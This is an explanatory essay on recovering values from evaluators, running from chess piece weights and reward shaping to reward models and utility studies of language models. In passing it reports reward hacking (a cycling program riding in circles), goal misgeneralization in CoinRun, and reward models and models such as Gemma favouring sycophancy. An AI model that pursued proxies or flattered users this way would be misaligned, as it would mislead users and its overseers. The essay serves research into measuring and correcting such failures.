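The queen moves the same way in standard chess, Atomic chess and Antichess. By the Elo formula, however, a player with an extra queen should score 98% against an equally strong opponent in standard chess, 78% in Atomic chess and 41% in Antichess.

Piece weights are usually divided by the pawn's weight, but doing so here would hide the most important difference, which is their sign. In Antichess the pawn and the other pieces all have negative weights, so the ratios are positive: 1 for the pawn, 0.77 for the knight, 1.2 for the bishop, 1.0 for the rook and 1.4 for the queen. Someone who saw only these ratios would wrongly conclude that Antichess players should try to keep their queens.

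The goal in Antichess is always to lose every piece, but an extra piece can hinder that goal early in the game and help later. At 10 to 19 half-moves an extra rook was worth −80 points, but at 90 to 99 it was worth +98. The bishop rose from −68 to +21, while the knight fell from −38 to −101. The late figures come from only 22,045 positions and exclude games that had already ended, but Pav considers the pattern consistent with how people play. A player with only pawns left has few moves to choose from, whereas a player with a rook can probably avoid unwanted captures and choose when to give up the rook.

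In Atomic chess, the goal is nearly the same as in standard chess, but the weights are about a fifth to two fifths as large. One capture can remove several pieces, so a material lead is less secure, and Pav calls Atomic the more positional game.

Horde chess changes the goal for only one player. White starts with 36 pawns and Black wins by capturing everything White has, so taking pawns is part of Black's goal. Yet the pawn's weight is 60 points, slightly lower than the 68 that a similar formula gives in standard chess. The other weights fall further, by 25 to 30% for the knight, bishop and rook and by 14% for the queen. Pav doubts that the pawn difference means much in Horde, so the pawn's weight may be unreliable. But a researcher could not tell from these weights that capturing pawns had become part of one player's goal.

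### Paying for material without changing the best play

A theorem about training rewards makes the problem precise. Programmers often add rewards to speed up learning, but these can teach the program the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides on the theorem, cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

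Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current position and s′ is the next one. The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each position, and γ is the discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. AlphaZero does not discount results, so γ is 1 here. A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Adding F to the reward, which is called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to leave it unchanged.

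The reason is that nearly everything cancels. Over a whole game, the extra rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, which add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Φ must be zero in all final positions. The total is then −Φ(s₀), however the game goes. Every policy's value falls by the same amount:

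V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 0.05 per point of material lead on the 1-3-3-5-9 scale, and White is a rook ahead, so Φ is 0.25. White can either sacrifice the queen and force checkmate, or win a bishop and allow a draw.

| | Queen sacrifice and mate | Win a bishop, then draw |
|---|---|---|
| Material lead after the first step | −4 | 8 |
| Extra reward for that step | −0.45 | +0.15 |
| Extra reward when the game ends | +0.20 | −0.40 |
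| Result | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Both totals are 0.25 lower than the results alone, so the sacrifice is still better by exactly 1. White receives a reward for taking the bishop, but the same amount is subtracted when the game ends. Without this subtraction, a player with an easy checkmate could gain by first capturing the opponent's remaining pieces.

The theorem originally covered a single decision-maker. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends it to games with several players, so it also applies to chess. In these games, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

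Shaping does change the weights in a regression on value. Suppose each point of material adds 0.10 to the value of a position when training rewards only results, so that a rook's weight is 0.50. If the S-shaped curve is ignored, the weight changes as follows:

| Φ per point of material | Immediate reward for winning a rook | Rook's weight in the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
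| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The more training rewards winning a rook, the less the rook appears to be worth afterwards, because value counts only future rewards. A player who is a rook ahead has already received the reward and will later have it deducted. The best play is the same in every row, so a value-head regression could find ordinary, zero or negative piece values for engines that play identically. Outcome regression would give the same piece values for all of them, so it could not show that their rewards differed.

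Real training might not follow the theorem exactly. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) showed that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that this holds for nonlinear models, which include neural networks. A network trained with shaping could end up playing differently from one trained without it, because neither reaches perfect play.

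### What behaviour reveals about reward

AlphaZero's reward is public, so nobody has to infer it. For people, animals and systems whose training is secret, researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. A central difficulty was that some of these rewards are useless. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no choice is then better than another (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient).

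Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. If the player always makes one of the best moves, the data fit every reward under which the same moves are best. If the player makes mistakes at random, and worse mistakes are rarer, the data also indicate how much worse one move is than another. If a player chooses the second-best move 40% of the time, it is probably only slightly worse than the best move, while a rate of 1% would suggest a larger gap. Even then, potential-based shaping remains undetectable, so no number of standard chess games could show whether such a player was also receiving the material reward in the example above.

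Rewards are also ambiguous in situations that never arise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that they can change freely wherever the observed policy never goes. For example, if an engine always wins before getting nine queens, its games can't show whether it has a special reward for having that many.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing the same player under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about its reward if its choices vary at random in a known way. For chess, this suggests watching a system with a fixed reward play under several sets of rules. Skalse and colleagues also warn about predicting from one environment to another. If the reward may depend on the next state, rewards that fit equally well under the old rules can imply almost anything about moves whose consequences have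 changed.

More assumptions can also produce a unique answer. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and assumed that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. In the simplest version, the players choose at the same time from m and n options, and their choices give m + n − 2 equations for the unknown weights. The solution is unique if enough of the equations are independent. With 30 options each, there would be 58 equations, more than enough for five piece weights.

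But the uniqueness depends on choosing the right features. A researcher who assumed the payoff was a weighted sum of piece counts could get five piece weights even for a player rewarded only for checkmate, because the method returns the closest fit. A poor fit would be a warning sign, but in chess the fit might look quite good because material predicts winning.

### The opponent and the player's own later moves

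Value also depends on who is playing. The value head of Leela Chess Zero predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a contempt setting that adjusts these predictions for the players' difference in rating. The setting doesn't change the network's parameters or the move probabilities from its policy head. Leela's developers therefore recommend searching at least 10,000 positions, so that the adjusted predictions have time to affect the choice of move.

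The grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of using Leela to find opening ideas against an opponent rated 400 points lower. The program then looks for sharper play, as he explains in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*. The same rating difference has less influence when both players are assumed to be stronger, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024).

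The Elo formula gives a rough idea of how a rating gap changes the effect of losing a piece. Using the 250-point knight weight from Pav's engine games, losing a knight against an equal opponent lowers the expected score from 50% to 19%, a drop of 31 percentage points. Against an opponent rated 400 points lower, it falls from 91% to 70%, a drop of 21. A regression with a term for the rating gap could correct for this. It would be harder to correct for contempt's bias toward complicated positions, where a piece may be worth more or less than usual.

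Leela has a setting for the value of a draw, separate from its contempt setting. A draw normally counts as 0, but setting it to −1 makes a draw as bad for White as a loss, as in Armageddon tie-breaks. This changes Leela's goal, whereas contempt changes its forecast of how well each side will play. Either setting could change the piece weights fitted to Leela's evaluations, and a reader could not tell from the weights alone which one the user had changed.

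A piece's value also depends on the player's skill. An extra rook in the endgame is worth little to a beginner who does not know how to checkmate with it. The weights fitted to AlphaZero's value head changed a good deal during training, although its reward stayed the same.

### When a weight exposes a proxy

A system trained on one reward can learn to pursue a proxy, meaning something that usually goes with that reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the default levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin after training, the program still ran to the end of the level.

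The researchers then compared the program's value estimates for images from different stages of a level, with and without the coin. This is much like calculating a removal value for a chess piece. The program assigned high value to reaching the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. Its actions followed a slightly different proxy, moving right. In this case the value estimates revealed a mistaken goal, but not exactly the one that controlled the program's behaviour.

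In chess, CoinRun's wall would correspond to material and its coin to winning. AlphaZero seems less likely to learn to pursue material as a proxy for winning, because the side with more material loses many self-play games. In CoinRun, even modest variety in training was enough to prevent a similar mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins placed at random in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. A proxy might still survive in kinds of positions that self-play rarely reaches. Leela's policy head missed winning sacrifices that its value head rated more highly, which is another reason to examine moves and evaluations separately.

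### A test with retraining

To test whether an engine treats material as a proxy for winning, researchers can change the game so that extra material no longer helps and see whether the engine adapts. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) offers a starting point for the design. The study took networks trained on one version of a board game, trained them further on another, and compared them with networks trained on the second version from scratch. It also reset the final layers before retraining, which a proxy test should avoid because it could erase the weights being tested.

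The test could go as follows:

1. Train a network on standard chess and fit piece weights to v, using a fixed set of quiet positions.
2. Make three copies. Continue training one as before, train one with material shaping, and train one on Antichess.
3. Train a fresh network on Antichess for comparison.
4. Refit the weights at regular intervals, on the original positions and on positions from Antichess games, without any search. Keep the raw weights, since dividing by the pawn's would hide a change of sign.
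5. Record the moves as well, with and without search.

| Copy | Expected change if the weights follow value | Possible sign of a material proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Little or none | – |
| Material shaping at 0.05 per point | The rook's weight falls by about 0.25, and play stays much the same | The engine gives up wins to gain material |
| Antichess | The weights approach those of the fresh network | The weights stay higher, or the engine keeps protecting its pieces |

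The copy with reward shaping is a check on the method, because theory predicts the size of the change. Its value head would need a range wider than −1 to 1 to fit the extra rewards.

If the recovered weights were unchanged immediately after the switch to Antichess, that would prove nothing, because the network would have had no chance to learn the new goal. A person who hadn't been told about the switch would also keep protecting their queen. Slow change afterwards is weak evidence too, since neural networks may take a long time to unlearn any strong pattern. Retraining an Antichess network on standard chess would help test this explanation. If its weights changed just as slowly, the delay would probably have little to do with material in particular.

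Captures are compulsory in Antichess, so the moves to record are those where the engine can choose whether to offer a piece or keep it safe. Suppose that, after long retraining, v correctly predicts that giving away a knight would win, but the policy head still gives more probability to moves that protect it. The value-head regression would then look normal, and only the engine's moves would show that it still keeps material as a proxy for winning.

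## Does the method work on reward models and language models?

The closest counterpart to AlphaZero's value head is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training. Researchers can fit weights to its scores much as they fit piece values to v, and edit one feature of an answer much as they remove a piece. Language models don't produce such a score, so researchers ask them to choose between outcomes and infer numbers from the choices. Those numbers predict further choices with over 90% accuracy. But the exchange rates calculated from them, for example between lives in different countries, can change several-fold with the wording of the question.

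### What chess provides

Estimating piece values is easier than most problems of this kind, because chess happens to supply everything the method needs:

| What the method needs | Chess engine | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for each case | v for every position | A score for every answer | None, so researchers infer it from choices |
| Features to count | Pieces | Length and formatting, while correctness needs a judge | Quantities in the options, such as lives or dollars |
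| A common unit | The pawn, or the expected result | No natural unit | Whichever good the researcher picks |
| A human scale | 1-3-3-5-9 | No scale, but people can judge the same answers | Surveys, which differ between countries |
| Results that check the evaluator | Wins, draws and losses | Only for answers that someone can verify | None for most moral choices |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Outcome regression gave a sensible order of piece values even for an engine with a random evaluation, because the games still had winners. If a reward model overrates flattery, there is no final result, like a win or a loss, to correct the error. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, since a computer can check many of the answers.

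### Fitting weights to a reward model's scores

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, after people have marked the answer they prefer. The network gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts them into the probability that people prefer the first:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the logistic link function again. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves P unchanged, so only differences between answers to the same question have a meaning. Researchers can therefore fit

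r₁ − r₂ = w·(f₁ − f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ list the features of the two answers and w lists the weights. The difference in features plays the part of the material difference.

In an invented example, a reward model adds 1.2 to the score for a correct answer, 0.3 for every extra 100 words, 0.2 for a bulleted list and 0.5 for agreeing with the user's opinion. Correctness is then worth as much as 400 extra words. A wrong answer that is 200 words longer than a correct one, contains a list and agrees with the user gains 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3, slightly more than the 1.2 for being correct. The reward model would predict that people prefer the wrong answer 52% of the time.

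Some features are as easy to count as pawns. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold type. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) subtracts the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's in each of 74,508 pairs. Correctness and agreement with the user are harder to measure because a person or another model has to judge them, and the judge's mistakes become errors in the regression.

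The features also tend to occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models rely on several linked features, especially length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one training method it describes, 90.2% of the grading weight was on criteria an answer meets by including something, and longer answers met more of them. A weight on length therefore partly reflects the extra content, just as a rook's weight includes the mobility that rooks usually have. Penalising length alone can also push training towards another feature, such as confidence.

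The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is itself a weighted sum, so anyone can read its weights as they could read Shannon's. The researchers fitted it to the choices that Gemma, a Google language model, made while following written principles from Anthropic. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the fit had recovered a tendency in Gemma's choices that the principles were supposed to prevent.

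To fix this, the researchers fitted another version in which undesirable behaviour could not have a positive weight. This is reasonable for building a reward model, but anyone studying the choices could no longer treat the sign of the weight as evidence. Requiring the queen to have a positive value in Antichess would cause the same problem.

### Editing answers instead of removing pieces

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature of an answer at a time and compared the scores. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature, for instance by padding it with redundant phrases. The difference

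r(exaggerated answer) − r(plain answer)

has the same form as a removal value.

Rewriting can change other things, such as the tone. The language model therefore rewrote the answer again to produce a new plain version, and the researchers compared the exaggerated answer with that version instead of the original. Side effects of rewriting should then affect both answers and largely cancel out.

The researchers tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges, and had three people judge each pair of answers. The models preferred the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with that majority more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked the lists too.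 A strong preference in a reward model therefore does not necessarily differ from what people prefer.

Some of the 39.4% disagreement must come from the human judges. If each judge has a 70% chance of picking the answer most people would prefer, a majority of three has a 78% chance, so even a model that always picked that answer would disagree with the judges on 22% of pairs. Choosing at random would produce 50% disagreement. The correlations are clearer evidence that reward models and humans choose differently. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice but −0.12 with the human choice.

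These percentages are not yet comparable to piece values, because they measure how often an edit raised the score, not by how much. An edit that adds 0.01 counts the same as one that adds 3. Averaging the score differences would give a weight for each feature, and dividing each weight by the weight for 100 words would give something like a scale.

The weights probably come partly from the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. After the researchers trained the reward models further on pairs that labeled the exaggerated answer as worse, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

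### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of this kind on language models, *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to choose the outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B".

They then fitted a random-utility model, which gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

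P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, is another S-shaped link function. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. Unlike a surrogate model in chess, this formula doesn't add up features. Each outcome has its own two parameters, as if every chess position had a separate value.

In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues estimated 1,000 parameters from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, with 20 answers for each pair. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices in pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

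This is good evidence that the choices have a consistent order. It is weaker evidence about the close comparisons that exchange rates depend on, because the researchers picked the test pairs at random and most random pairs are probably easy.

To calculate the rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good, such as 10 or 1,000 lives saved in a certain country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

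U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

N is the quantity, and each good has its own a and b. Setting the curves for two goods equal shows how many units of one are worth a given number of the other. When both have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rates were roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christians' lives for one atheist's.

A large rate can mean that the model strongly prefers one country to another, or that its utilities barely change with the number of lives. Suppose the curves for two countries are 0.2 apart. If the slope a is 0.5, one life in the preferred country is worth 1.5 in the other. If a is 0.1, it is worth 7.4, even though the gap is the same. The researchers dropped goods whose utilities were too far from the fitted curve, but this would not remove a nearly flat curve, which can fit very well.

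### Wording, order and reasoning

To check whether the utilities were stable, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and put the questions in the middle of long programming logs. The utilities were highly correlated across these versions. But when outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid, the correlation can be high even if the ratio between the utilities of two similar outcomes changes a lot.

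The original question also leaves open what happens to the people in the option the model doesn't choose. The model may read it as asking which piece of news is better, and news can imply other facts. For example, news that 100 miners have been rescued implies that a mine collapsed. A rerun of the published code with the original wording gave 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. When each option also stated who would die, the figure fell to 1.7, and the figure for Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

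Mazeika has replied that the question is meant to evaluate states of the world, so a wording that changes those states should change the utilities. Mazeika also accepts that the models don't have a single utility function, and reports that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. This reply defends the consistency of the choices within one wording, but gives little support to quoting "ten to one" as GPT-4o's value for American lives.

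Wording can change a language model's choice even when the situation is the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave several model families two logically equivalent versions of a choice. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other.

The order of the options is a smaller problem. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. For example, GPT-4o always chose "A" between $3,000 and a car, but had a definite preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. The explanation is convincing for a model that has no option to express indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and the resulting utilities predicted other choices better.

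A stricter test checks the sizes of the values as well as their order. If a rook is worth five pawns and a knight three, exchanging a knight for a rook should be worth two pawns. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic to purchases. Language models were asked how much a person would pay for each of two items, and what payment would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The paper concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so the results don't directly contradict the 92% for GPT-4o, but they suggest that a model can rank options accurately and still give unreliable amounts. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found coherent trade-offs only rarely when the choices concerned situations specific to AI systems.

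### Choices and behaviour

A chess engine's moves provide a separate check on weights fitted to its evaluations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar check on language models. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. Then they asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in half of the prompts and low in the other half. Other models judged the work without knowing whether the outcome was ranked high or low.

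| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked rather than low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Extra instruction to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome rather than none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell, which rules out the simplest explanations for this result. It seems that a model can consistently rank one outcome above another without working harder to get the outcome it ranks higher.

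Preferences can still affect behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task earned a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive the money. The results may differ because persistence is easier to vary than the quality of an essay, or because the recipients differed more than Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out another check, which tests whether the preferences models show in fifteen choice tests are consistent with those inferred from strategic games. Since preferences don't reliably carry over from one setting to another, anyone who wants to know how a model will act should measure its actions.

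### Randomising the features

In a conjoint design, researchers build every option from randomly chosen features and estimate how much each feature affects the choice. This avoids the problem of compensation, because an option that lacks one feature is no more likely to have others that make up for it. On average, options with and without a feature differ only in that feature.

The largest human example is the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports 39.61 million choices by 2.3 million people. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, the change in the probability of sparing someone when one feature changes and the others vary at random. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gives its range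 as −1 to 1, where 0 means the feature makes no difference. Worldwide, being young rather than old raised the probability of being spared by 0.49, or 49 percentage points.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models 10,000 such scenarios with nine features, including age, sex, social status and the number of people. It then measured the distance between the features' effects on each model's answers and their effects on people's answers. This distance also includes differences unrelated to morals, because random answers shrink all the effects and people usually answer less consistently than models. Dividing each effect by that of a reference feature, as with the pawn, would remove most of these differences.

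Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, did divide. They wrote 28 life stories and randomly varied the person's income, age at death, year of birth, health and hardship at work. A sample of 2,907 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs of lives. The researchers estimated that people answered at random 30% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 9%, which by itself would make the model's effects about 30% larger. With income as the reference feature, its weights compare with the human ones as follows:

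| Weight relative to income (people = 1) | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Living longer | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Hardship at work | 0.69 | 1.75 |

When GPT-5.4 answered directly, both weights, which measure how much each feature affects the choice, were within 50% of the human values, and the researchers could not rule out that they were equal. With reasoning, the model predicted individual choices between lives slightly better, but its weights were further from the human values.

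### The problems from chess

Randomising the features deals with correlated features only if each feature can be changed without changing the others. Making an answer longer usually adds information, and making the person in a story richer may also imply better health care. Removing a pawn causes the same problem because it also opens a line for the rook behind it.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of positions. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly bad, so their figure of over 50% may not apply to requests for comfort or general advice.

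Because of saturation, the mix of test cases also changes the average effect, even when the moral view stays the same. Suppose that being young raises a person's chance of rescue by 30 percentage points when the two groups are the same size, but by only 2 points when one is larger, because group size then nearly determines the choice. The average effect is 16 points if half of the scenarios have equal groups, and 4.8 points if a tenth of them do.

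Random-utility models include a link function, which helps, but they cannot recover large differences from a few answers. A model that chooses an outcome 99% of the time will give the same answer in all 20 samples about 82% of the time, so its preference is hard to distinguish from one of 99.99%. Mazeika and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing new pairs whose estimated utilities are close, where the link function is steep. A reward model can have a similar weakness to Stockfish's network, because once it scores one answer well above another, training does little to correct the size of the gap.

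Tests of reward models and language models also often use unnatural inputs. Few real users offer a chatbot a kayak, and a two-line question about who should die is obviously hypothetical. Leela's developers could tell from their network's poor play that it had trouble with positions that had missing bishops, but nobody can play out a choice between strangers' lives to check whether the model understood it.

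Human judgments also vary, so the standard for comparison is a range. In the study of life stories, two people who saw the same pair agreed only 61% of the time, and a person who saw the same pair again made the same choice 74% of the time. Moral Machine results differ between countries, and the project's website rescales them so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. A country at 0 may therefore still strongly prefer to spare the young, and a researcher who compared a model's unscaled effect with these scores would find a false difference.

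### Dividing by a weight near zero

The choice of unit can cause more problems here than in chess, where an extra pawn reliably helps. Suppose a good has a weight of 0.40, and a researcher can state its value in dollars or coffee mugs. The weight is 0.20 for $1,000 and 0.02 for a mug, each with a margin of error of 0.03.

| Unit | Unit's weight at the low end | Best estimate | Unit's weight at the high end |
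|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| One mug | −40 | 20 | 8 |

The good is worth about two thousand dollars, give or take a few hundred. In mugs, it might be worth 8, 20, any larger number, or a negative number. The data are equally precise in both rows, and the second estimate is useless only because it is divided by the value of a mug.

In the study of life stories, GPT-5.4's weight for good health was 4.69 times the human weight when it answered directly. But the human weight was smaller than its standard error, so it could easily have been zero. Abdel Haq and colleagues rightly call the human figure too noisy for a useful comparison. Researchers should publish the weights and their margins of error before dividing, and choose a unit whose weight is clearly different from zero.

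The researchers should also test the procedure on an evaluator whose weights they know, ideally the reward model that consists of a weighted sum. They could edit answers, record how its scores change, and check whether the procedure recovers its weights. For a language model, they could specify exchange rates in the instructions, tell it to choose accordingly, and check whether the forced choices recover those rates. If the method failed on rates the researchers had supplied, readers would have little reason to trust the rates it finds without instructions.

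### Agreement through imitation

AlphaZero learned from its own games, so human opinions about piece values couldn't influence it. Its values came out close to the human scale, which means two largely independent sources gave similar results. Reward models learn directly from human preferences, and language models learn from text in which people argue about morals, describe good lives and report survey results. If the weights recovered from these models match human ones, the models may simply have learned what people say.

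Agreement between language models is weak confirmation for the same reason. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suspect that this is because they train on overlapping text. Agreement among ten models might therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources.

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 before anyone had published the human results, so the model could not have copied those results. It must have inferred the trade-offs from other things people had written. This makes the model useful for predicting human choices, which was the purpose of the study, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.4 wants a long life.

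A disagreement with human values does not prove that a model has independent goals. An odd exchange rate could come from the wording, a nearly flat curve, or the way the training text describes certain groups. Copied preferences can still be harmful, since a model that has learned a prejudice from text can act on it.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests for imitation directly. The researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told language models that they were worth exactly the same but that people tended to prefer one of them. Each model then chose between a safe payment and a lottery with equal chances of 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. If a model is told that people prefer Tanas, and it accepts 5 Tanas instead of the lottery but refuses 5 Tenits, it is giving up half of the expected value for a preference it has only just heard about. If it is imitating that preference,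 reversing the story should reverse its choices. If the model still preferred Tanas, imitation of the story could not explain it.
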